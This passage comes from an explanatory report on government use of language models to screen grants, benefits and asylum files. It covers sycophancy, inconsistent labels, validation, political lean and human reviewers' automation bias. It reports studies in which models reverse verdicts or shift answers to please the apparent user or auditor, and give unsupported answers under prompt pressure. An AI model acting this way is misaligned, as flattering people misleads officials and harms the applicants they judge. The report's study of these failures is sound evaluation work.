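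Researchers have observed such shifts in conversations about personal disputes. In an example from *SyPS* (2026), a model judged a user to be in the wrong but reversed its verdict on the same dispute when the user's wording asked for validation. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares a model's detached evaluation of a post with its reply when the same post comes from the user.

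In a test closer to DOGE's exercise, ProPublica asked one of the models behind ChatGPT to read about 3,500 descriptions of science grants as if it were an investigative journalist looking for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI. The model tried to describe how each project might fit those themes, though for some it could not. Because the prompt told the model what to look for, the result illustrates the risk but does not measure it.

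Wang and Song provide the best evidence on current models. When they promised a bonus for every specific answer, Luna supplied an unsupported occupation for 29% of celebrities, up from 17%. A warning that inaccurate annotators would be removed raised the share from 17% to 26%. The other two models hardly changed, and almost none of the three models' labels contradicted the text. Pressure in the prompt can therefore produce unsupported answers, but apparently only from some models, and mainly where the file contains no evidence either way.

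An experiment on the humanities grants could test McMahon's suggestion. The exhibits published by ACLS include the 1,162 descriptions and the prompt. Researchers could put each description to the version of ChatGPT that Fox used, or the closest one still available, under four conditions:

- the original prompt in a new conversation
- the same prompt after a sentence saying that the user wants to find grants to cancel
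- the same prompt after a sentence saying that the user wants to find grants to protect
- the original prompt near the end of a long conversation full of similar requests.

They would need several runs of each to know how much the answers vary by chance. If ChatGPT is sycophantic on this task, it should answer "Yes" more often for the user who wants to cancel grants than for the one who wants to protect them. But Fox stated no purpose, so McMahon's explanation also requires more "Yes" answers late in a long conversation than in a new one. It matters whether Fox used one conversation or many, because a model normally can't see earlier requests if each description goes into a separate session without memory.

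If all four conditions gave similar results, the breadth of the question would be a more likely cause of the errors. Researchers could check this by replacing "relate at all to" with "provide or advance", the words of Trump's order. A sharp fall in "Yes" answers would show that the original wording had caused many of the errors.

### Different answers on repeated runs

Mamaev and colleagues reran some of their texts through Claude Sonnet 5 with the same prompt, and 8.2% of 182 labels changed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a spot check in which a model named Luna judged 82 items twice against a list of grading criteria and gave the same verdict on 71 (86.6%). Another model in that study was more consistent. About 3% of its verdicts on chemistry answers changed at least once in five runs, all on items to which it gave close to even odds.

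*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that outputs can differ between runs even when overall performance is similar. If 8% of labels change between two runs, 80 out of 1,000 applicants get a different result, but the total number of flags may stay the same. An agency that runs the model only once won't see that those 80 results were unstable.

A model can assign the same label each time it runs but cite different evidence for it. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes five runs of 70 prompts on regulatory documents, using several current models, including Claude Opus 5.5. With some set-ups, no label changed. Depending on the set-up, the models cited different passages across runs for up to 30 of the prompts whose label stayed the same. An applicant given such a citation as the reason for a refusal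 might have been given a different one in another run.

Sending files in batches can also cause errors. Mamaev and colleagues submitted texts to Sonnet up to 50 at a time. In the fake news task, where single-sentence claims often lacked the facts that the definitions required, Sonnet tended to give a whole batch the same label. When the researchers resubmitted one batch, all 50 labels changed from "indeterminate" to "exclude". An agency can avoid this by submitting files one at a time. It can also run each file several times and have a person decide the cases where the label changes, although this won't catch mistakes that the model makes every time.

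### What counts as an error when officials disagree?

McDonald and Fox disagreed about whether the Colfax massacre documentary was DEI. Suppose a model flags 63 of 100 grants. One official thinks 10 of the 100 promote DEI, another thinks 60 do, and the model has flagged all of these. Its precision is about 16% by the first official's standard and 95% by the second's.

Even experts who share a set of categories normally disagree on some cases. In *LAMUS* (2026), two experts independently labelled 600 sentences from US Supreme Court cases by their role in the argument and disagreed on 12.7%. A model that differed from one expert at that rate might be no worse than the other. The reference labels can also be wrong. In the study of security documents, reviewers examined 25 cases in which the model differed from the reference and found the reference wrong in 15.

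An agency should find out why its experts disagree before it counts errors. If one of them overlooked a sentence, they can reread the file and correct the label. If they agree on what the file says but not on what "DEI" means, someone with authority has to choose a definition that fits the order or statute the agency is applying. Until then, the agency can only report a separate error rate for each definition. If it has to act before then, it could limit itself to files that count as DEI under every serious definition, which seems a reasonable precaution before taking away someone's grant.

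### How to validate a classifier

Validation starts with a written definition of what qualifies and what doesn't. The definition should include examples of borderline cases and a rule for files that lack the necessary information. Officials should settle it before they see the model's results, or they may adjust the definition to fit the results.

Next, several experts label a sample of files without knowing the model's answers. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of news about political pressure on the US central bank, has a good procedure for this. Its raters labelled 250 articles using the same definitions as the models, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. They worked no more than two hours a day so that their attention didn't slip. The sample included articles from each category the models had assigned, because a purely random sample would have contained too few of the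 rare kinds.

An agency should sample both flagged and unflagged files, then weight the results. If it checks 100 of 180 flagged files and 100 of 820 unflagged ones, each missed case it finds among the unflagged files represents about eight in all 820.

The agency should then measure how often the experts agree with one another. A simple percentage can mislead when most files belong to one category. If two experts each mark 90% of files "no", they will agree on 82% by chance alone. A common score called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. If these two experts agree on 87% of the files, kappa is only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, annotators agreed 80.6% of the time on whether a user had given a cue, but a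 similar corrected score was only 0.46. A low score usually means that the definition needs work, and there is little point in measuring the model against it until that is done.

Once the expert labels are settled, the agency can calculate the model's precision and the share of true cases it misses. It should repeat these calculations with several prompts that mean the same thing. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes using agreement between such prompts as a standard measure of reliability. A model's confidence score cannot replace these checks, as *Beyond accuracy* also notes. In the education study, 11 of the 150 high-confidence labels still needed correction.

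Error rates for each group matter as much as the overall rate, because errors that fall mostly on one group distort comparisons. For grants, the groups might be the administration that made the award, the subject of the project or the type of institution. Measuring these rates takes many labelled files. If the model wrongly flags 10% of 100 files that should pass, the true rate could plausibly be about six points higher or lower. With 100 such files in each of two groups, a gap of less than about eight points could easily be due to chance.

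An agency that only wants to know how common something is may not need a model. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone led to false differences between groups about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But such a small sample misses many real differences.

Validation takes little time, given the decisions that depend on it. At five minutes a file, two experts who each labelled the same 250 grant descriptions would need about 42 hours in total, and DOGE spent about three weeks at the NEH before the notices went out. The agency would have to repeat at least part of the work whenever it changed the prompt or the supplier updated the model. It should also record which version it used. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the latest version of one model in its main runs but did not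 log which version produced the answers.

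## Do models favour one political side, and does it affect their decisions?

Most language models give left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires. Researchers have repeated this finding across many models and countries, and few dispute it. How much it matters to an agency is less certain, because questionnaires measure opinions, while officials usually decide whether a file meets a criterion. A model could favour higher taxes on a questionnaire and still treat grants from both parties alike, or score in the middle and still wrongly flag more posts from one side.

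### Political questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements. Respondents rate each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The quiz converts the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, an economic score running from left to right and a social score running from libertarian to authoritarian.

A model's score depends partly on how researchers give it the test. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models, which anyone can download, in 300 configurations each. They varied the language, the wording of the instructions, the order of the answers and several other details, and repeated the tests for each political role they assigned to the models. Without an assigned role, the larger models came out, on average, economically left and socially libertarian. Switching among the 14 languages often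 moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

Some answering habits look like political views unless the test corrects for them. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", gets a social score of +4.36, which looks clearly authoritarian even though the content of the statements had no effect on its answers. Debevc and colleagues cancelled out this effect by also running the test with the answers and their labels reversed. The smallest model they tested then scored close to zero. That could look like moderation, but only half its answers pointed towards the libertarian left, as they would if it had answered at random. For the largest model in the same family, Google's Gemma 3, the share was about 70%, so many of its answers still pointed the other way despite a clear lean.

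### Does the asker's identity change the answers?

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that questionnaires partly measure a model's tendency to please whoever seems to be asking. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, using the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from Pew, a US polling organisation. When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

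On the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide the parties, the models' usual answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70% to 77% of the time. When a sentence added to the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When it identified the asker as a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to between 85% and 93%.

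Törnberg and Schimmel think the effect is lopsided because the standard test prompt already suggests a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Introducing the asker as a university researcher hardly changed the results, which fits this explanation.

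The effect of the Republican cue is too large to dismiss, but it is less certain why the effects are lopsided. A share that starts above 70% has much more room to fall than to rise. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models that started furthest left also shifted the most to the right, which they take as evidence against a fixed ideology. But they tested only six models, and any chance error in a starting score also affects the shift measured from it. They acknowledge that a model's account of what the asker wants may not reveal what produced its answer. They also accept that the left lean under default prompts is real.

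Agencies often state in the prompt who is asking and why. If a model's labels shifted with these details, as the opinions in Törnberg and Schimmel's study did, the same model could lean in opposite directions under successive administrations. The study didn't test classification, so an agency would have to check this by running the same files with and without such details.

### Comparing models with legislators and voters

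Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models to vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They gave the models only the part of each motion that proposed action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. They compared the models' votes with each party's and placed the models and parties on a map based on expert ratings of the parties.

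The models were mostly centre-left, well away from the conservative right. The Dutch results were more mixed, with the models near progressive parties on economics but closer to moderate or mildly traditional ones on social and cultural questions.

Testing models on thousands of real motions gives a broader picture than using a few dozen statements chosen by experts. Some artefacts remain, because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree more with parties that support most motions, whatever the subject. Chen and colleagues also tested mostly small or old models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so their results may not hold for the models agencies use now.

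In a Swiss study, the apparent politics of newer models depended on how they were tested. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find like-minded candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. All 66 came out left of the parliamentary centre. He then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026, using the government's official booklets. He left Gemini out of the main analysis because it refused 98% of the questions in the main test.

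The remaining eight models looked centrist on the referenda, where they agreed with the centrist party Die Mitte 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats. On the questionnaire, they agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it would agree with on the referenda, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

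Barmettler concludes that the leftward lean may not extend beyond abstract questions. Another possible explanation is that the models learned some of the results in training. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 votes, including 12 of the 13 closest. A model that recalled the results would look centrist if the centre parties were usually on the winning side. Votes held after a model's training data ends would be a better test. The change from a four-point scale to yes-or-no answers also exaggerates some differences between the two instruments.

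Two models were biased towards voting no, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referenda and Mistral on 40. If an agency used such a model to recommend new projects, it might get poor advice even if the model rejected proposals from both sides about equally.

### Ratings of chat answers

Researchers can also ask people to judge a model's full answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), GPT's default answers had an average approval score of 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Gemini, Claude and Llama also scored higher with the liberal side. Grok's answers leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left slant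 in some of the most popular models. According to the school, a small change to the prompt made many of the models take a more neutral stance.

Developers run their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults:

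- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The older models' scores reached 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. That figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

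The choice of grader can affect the result of a political bias test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded answers to a sample of 250 prompts from a test that a Claude model normally grades. The two graders differed most on Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

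These tests suit a public chatbot, whose users notice tone and balance. They are less useful for screening, because a one-word flag has no tone and can't cover one side more fully than the other. A model could pass OpenAI's test and still flag one party's grants more often.

### Changing only the political cue

The most direct way to test whether a model's political lean affects its decisions is to swap the party named in a file, but the swap must be done carefully to be fair. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes a good method, although it tests the effect of a candidate's opinion of AI, not their party. The researchers took 566 real résumés and rewrote each candidate's self-introduction to express trust in AI or scepticism about it. They left the qualifications unchanged and kept both versions professional in tone, so that a model would not mark down the sceptic for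 sounding hostile.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) comes close to testing a party swap on social media posts. It measured how often models wrongly flagged harmless posts, and how much that rate rose when a short prefix linked the post to a political topic. The table converts the increases into extra flags per 10,000 harmless posts.

| Model | Republican prefix | Democratic prefix |
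|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 116 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 106 | 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 0 |

The Republican prefix had the larger effect in all three models, though the gap for GPT-4 Turbo is small enough to be due to chance. All three models are now old. A topic prefix is also not the same as an author's party, and the models may have learned to associate Republican topics with the kinds of posts that moderators remove. This would not be a preference for Democrats, but it would do the same harm to people who are wrongly flagged.

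Deleting a party's name from a file may not hide the person's affiliation from a model. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) examined one model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for 190,491 tweets by US legislators. A single pattern in those numbers separated Republican from Democratic tweets with a score of 0.945, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strengthening or removing the pattern changed the text the model produced. If a model can recognise party from vocabulary and subject, a job application could reveal the applicant's party without naming it. Tam studied generated text, so it is uncertain how much the pattern would affect a yes-or-no label.

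### What tests with other cues suggest

In studies of job applications and benefits, researchers have varied race, gender and other personal traits more often than political party. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), for example, asked 100 questions about eligibility for government benefits while varying user traits such as ethnicity and religion, but not party.

Hiring tests give conflicting results even on race and gender. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models and found that they generally favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect after correction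 for the number of tests.

Vohra and Ravikiran think the design of an audit affects its result more than demographic bias does. In their experiments, the models detected obvious audits nearly every time, and the advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. An agency testing for party bias should therefore submit the two versions of a file separately, among ordinary files. If it has to show them together, it should reverse their order half the time.

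The evidence that political identity matters is stronger for countries in conflict. In *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), seven open models analysed legal scenarios in which one country attacked or harmed another. The researchers swapped the two countries and kept every other fact the same. Another model scored how differently the seven models treated the two versions, from 0 to 15, and people checked a sample. Because two long answers always differ somewhat, the researchers also ran the scenarios with fictional countries and with real ones not in conflict, for comparison.

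Every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than those in the control group, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. For some models, much of the gap arose because they declined to answer one version, or disputed its premise, but accepted the other. An asylum tool that behaved this way could produce a fuller summary for people fleeing one government than for those fleeing another. Abboud and colleagues didn't test asylum files, but their method would work for them.

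Models can also make value judgements based on nationality that the prompt didn't ask for, though an official might agree with them. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) asked models to choose who should receive a resource. Some treated the requester's country as a sign of need and favoured people from poorer regions, while small open models tended to favour requesters from the Global North.

### What a gap of three percentage points does

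Suppose two political sides each have 900 texts that a model should not flag. If it wrongly flags 5% of one side's texts and 8% of the other's, that is 45 texts for the first side and 72 for the second. The second side gets 60% more wrongful flags, even though the model passes 92% of its texts. An agency that published only the combined rate of 6.5% (117 of 1,800) would hide this gap.

A small check would probably miss it too. With 100 texts from each side, the same rates would give about 5 and 8 wrongful flags, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 900 from each, chance is a much less likely explanation.

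Even then, the gap doesn't prove that the model is biased against the second side. That side's supporters might write longer posts, or quote more insults in order to complain about them. To check, the agency could run the same 900 texts twice, changing only the party's name. Suppose the totals are again 45 and 72, and 40 of the texts are flagged in both versions. Then 5 are flagged only with the first party's name and 32 only with the second's. Some labels change between runs anyway, but random changes should fall about equally on both sides, so a split of 5 to 32 would be strong evidence that the party's name affects what the model flags.

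Even if this test found no effect, people on the second side would still face a higher risk of a wrongful flag on real files (8%, compared with 5% for the first side). The agency would need to find out which features of their texts caused the extra errors.

### Models with assigned political roles

To study the link between politics and classification in another way, Debevc and colleagues told the same eight models to adopt an ideology and then gave them texts to sort. The assigned ideology could greatly change a model's questionnaire score. One Gemma model scored −2.73 on economics without one, +6.94 as a free-market advocate and −7.42 as a Marxist.

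The effect on hate-speech detection was much smaller. The models classified 13,320 English texts about ten groups, including women, Muslims and Christians. The assigned ideology typically shifted a model's average probability of a "hate" label by a few hundredths, and by 0.13 at most. Debevc and colleagues call the effect modest, although a shift of 0.13 could change the label of many borderline texts. Performance depended more on the model and the group a text was about than on the assigned ideology.

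Roles reduced accuracy more on a second task, in which the models judged whether the wording of a debate topic was positive or negative about its subject. Accuracy fell by 9 to 12 percentage points on average with an ideological role, but by less than 3 with a centrist one. These figures are rough because there were only 30 topics.

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found larger political differences in hate-speech detection than Debevc and colleagues did. The small model Llama 3.1 8B flagged more posts when given a left-wing role than when given a right-wing one, whichever political group the posts attacked. The larger 70B version showed the clearest partisan divergence. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different texts, since Debevc and colleagues' ten groups didn't include political ones.

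The models in these studies were told to play a role, so none of the results directly measures a model's own political lean. But they are evidence against using a questionnaire score to predict screening errors. If moving a model from one end of the economic scale to the other can leave most hate-speech labels unchanged, a difference of two or three points between two vendors' models is a poor guide to which will treat the parties more evenly.

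### Dividing a social budget

A model's political lean can affect the result more when a task has no right answer. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas. They ran each model six times for Spain and six for Germany, with a short description of each country's problems.

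All four models gave pensions a much smaller share than European governments do, averaging 15.3% for Spain and 14.1% for Germany, compared with a benchmark of 40% to 45% based on OECD data. Housing got about 8.7% in the Spanish budgets, against a benchmark of about 2%, and employment got about twice its usual share.

Part of the pension gap arises because the models had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same budget, while the benchmark leaves these out. The models gave about 60% of the Spanish budget to the five areas that appear in both (pensions, health, family, employment and housing). Pensions received roughly 26% of that money, compared with 49% in the benchmark. This is a little over half the benchmark share, up from about a third before this adjustment. The same adjustment makes the extra spending on housing look even larger.

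The models also differed greatly from one another. On average, Claude gave pensions 25.6% of Spain's budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion on a budget of $390 billion. Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek produced the most similar budgets, so the country where a model was developed didn't explain the differences.

These choices don't fit neatly on a left-right scale, because one might expect a left-leaning model to protect pensions. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing gets more attention than pension commitments made decades ago. The prompt may also have contributed by mentioning Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, though it mentioned ageing too. Nobody told the models to stay close to current spending or to honour existing pension rights, so a low pension figure isn't an error in the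 way a wrongful flag is.

The budgets were hypothetical, and a finance ministry would notice if a draft cut pension spending by more than half. A grants office that asks a model to rank 200 acceptable applications by "public value" might not notice a similar preference, because it has no existing ranking to compare with the result.

### Can anyone define neutrality?

The US government treats neutrality as possible. In July 2025 the White House said that AI systems "must be free from ideological bias" and "pursue objective truth" (quoted in Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025, *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*). Federal rules on buying "unbiased AI" now depend on someone being able to tell whether a model meets such a standard.

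Political neutrality can be defined without finding a view that belongs to no side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* defines it as similar approval from people on both sides of an issue, and measures it one issue at a time to allow for people who are, for example, liberal on abortion and conservative on taxes. OpenAI's definition concerns the model's conduct, such as attributing opinions to the people who hold them. Models can be tested against either definition, including to check whether a new version has improved.

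Critics can reply that each definition depends on an earlier political choice. Approval depends on whom the researchers ask, and an answer about guns that divides Americans evenly might please almost nobody in Japan. Similarly, Debevc and colleagues note that the Political Compass quiz has hardly changed since 2001 and that there is no reason to think its zero point matches the average voter's views anywhere. Bernardelle and colleagues also point out that measures of bias often contain normative assumptions.

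Some questions shouldn't have a balanced answer. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 disputed issues, and their answers took a side on almost all of them. Answers from all nine supported equal rights for women, and few people would want a neutral answer on that. Answers from all nine also described American foreign policy as imperialist, which many Americans would consider biased. Someone has to decide that the foreign policy question needs balance and the women's rights question doesn't, because an approval score can't show this. An answer that pleased both sides could also be false on China's treatment of the Uyghurs, where DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government and the other eight models' answers described its actions as human rights violations.

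The critics seem right about open political questions. For screening, an agency can use a narrower standard, but it still has to choose one. Suppose each party's supporters submit 1,000 files, and 100 from the first party and 200 from the second meet a criterion. For both parties, a model catches 90% of the files that meet it and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 135 files from the first party and 220 from the second. Its error rates are equal, but the second party's supporters can complain that it flags them more often. To equalise the totals, the agency would have to miss more real cases among the second party's files or wrongly flag more of the first party's.

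Equal error rates are usually the better aim, because people who should pass are then equally likely to be wrongly flagged whichever party they support. The criterion for who should pass can still be unfair.

### Has model lean changed a government decision?

Nobody has traced any of the government decisions described so far to a model's own political lean, rather than to the criteria it was given. In the humanities case, the DEI question and the choice of Biden-era grants are enough to explain why the cancellations fell mostly on one side's priorities. The Veterans Affairs contracts contained little political text for a lean to affect. The visa program's criteria were openly political, and it isn't clear that a language model applied them.

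Political lean could still have affected some of these decisions undetected. The humanities grants are the best ones to check because the prompt and the descriptions are public. Researchers could take descriptions of projects with no connection to DEI, such as digitising a senator's papers, and change only the senator's party. If ChatGPT answered "Yes" more often for one party across many descriptions, that would be evidence of political lean under the prompt DOGE used. To link that lean to a particular cancellation, researchers would also need to show that the grant would have been kept if ChatGPT had answered "No", and few grants without a DEI mark were kept.

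## Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

When critics objected to the screening of veterans' contracts and the summaries of asylum interviews, the agencies replied that people make the decisions. That reply is reassuring only if those people notice when the model is wrong. In experiments, people who receive a model's advice usually do better on average than people working alone. But they accept a good deal of wrong advice, sometimes on questions they would have got right without it.

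### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an error of omission). An adjudicator might deny a valid claim because the model recommended denial, or overlook a forged payslip in a file that the model passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes such errors partly to people's preference for mental shortcuts and partly to a belief that the system's judgement is better than their own.

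Much of the early research was on aviation and medicine. Unlike a cockpit warning light, an LLM can give a fluent explanation for any answer. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), such explanations make its advice seem more credible.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias when they know the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing tasks from their own jobs showed little or no bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. The AI in that study may not have been a language model.

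These results are encouraging for agencies whose reviewers know their subject. But online workers may do badly partly because they hurry. An adjudicator with sixty files to finish also hurries, and may miss mistakes for the same reason.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The best evidence on benefits advice comes from Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations on the rules for food stamps. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, and the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each. The researchers set the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

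The control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time answered 76% correctly. Even those with a poor chatbot, which was right on 53% to 73% of the questions, answered 57% correctly.

Wrong suggestions, though, lowered caseworkers' accuracy on easy questions from 75% without a suggestion to about 30%. Caseworkers reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time, and this hardly varied with its quality. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy.

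The caseworkers also rejected good advice. Those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would be a poor remedy, because they would probably reject more correct suggestions too.

Reviewers in a real office might do better, because the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. These caseworkers also advise applicants on many programs, whereas the officials who decide food stamp claims specialise more and have more training in the rules. The fall to 30% is a rough figure, because it comes from only four easy questions with wrong suggestions.

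### Do people and models do better together?

The food stamp results allow a rough test of whether a reviewer and a model catch enough of each other's mistakes to do better together than either would alone. On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time unaided, 73% with a correct suggestion and about 19% with a wrong one. With a chatbot that was right 80% of the time, they would therefore get about 62% right (0.8 × 73 + 0.2 × 19), far more than the 38% they got unaided but less than the 80% they would get by copying every suggestion. If these rates held for any chatbot, the combination would beat both the caseworker and the chatbot only when the chatbot was right between about 36% and 41% of the time.

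*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports a similar shortfall with an older model, GPT-3.5. In one group, people with the model's help were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone.

Some people gain more from these tools than others. The Colorado unemployment trial found no gain on average, but two adjudicators told Magesh and colleagues that the tool often helped them find new topics to ask about. Quality reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it to those that adjudicators wrote unaided, though two people are too few to establish who benefits.

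Officials working without a model also make many mistakes. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials are incorrect. If a model is more accurate than the reviewer who checks it, an agency may be tempted to remove the reviewer. But accuracy can be measured only where the right answer is known, and it wasn't for the humanities grants. Accuracy also counts all errors equally, although wrongly ending someone's benefits is usually worse than paying them for an extra month.

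### Screening proposals and applicants

The experiment closest to grant screening used entries to a global health competition. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts and that GPT-4 recommended whether each proposal should pass or fail. Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than those without it to decide in line with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. They also made better decisions.

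Reviewers can also adopt a model's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 participants to choose three of five job candidates to interview. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favored one racial group, participants favored that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Hiring experience made no measurable difference. Under some conditions, participants followed the bias even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

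The 90% figure probably overstates how often a reviewer would follow bad advice when the evidence clearly contradicts it. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates about equally qualified, so participants had little reason to disagree with the advice. But an official who checks a flag against an undefined criterion also has little reason to disagree, because nothing in the file can show that the flag is wrong.

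Professionals did not remove discrimination in an earlier, larger experiment that used a statistical model instead of an LLM. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of job or loan applicants. One version of the model took gender and nationality into account. Participants who received its advice were told that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as often as other participants followed the advice of a fairer version.

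In a summary, Gaudeul and colleagues put that rate at 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so blind deference can't be the whole explanation. The professionals had their own preferences, and 60% favored German applicants. The fairer model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

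### Do explanations and warnings help?

Explanations mostly make people more likely to agree with the model. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 online participants predictions from GPT-4o about whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. The predictions were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect predictions and did not improve accuracy. Lane and colleagues found that explanations led evaluators to agree more with the AI without improving their decisions, and may have led them to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

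*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A reference to the exact line of the transcript would make an asylum summary easy to check in this way, unlike a paragraph arguing that the summary is accurate.

The same paper cites evidence that people rely less on a machine if they must decide before seeing its recommendation. An agency could have reviewers record their own view of each file first. This would use up much of the time the model was meant to save, so it makes most sense for serious decisions or for a sample of files.

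The evidence on warnings is mixed. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a permanent disclaimer tended to help people judge when to rely on an LLM. Other measures in that study reduced over-reliance but slowed people down. In the experiment with bankers and recruiters, the warning about discrimination didn't reduce how often they followed the model. In the hiring experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

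A public scandal may affect reviewers more than a line of text on a screen. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 civil servants soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used for childcare benefits. They found no "selective adherence", the tendency to follow an algorithm more readily when its advice matches a stereotype. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

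### Can a politically biased model sway its user?

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's political bias carries over to the people who use it. The participants were 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had given hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

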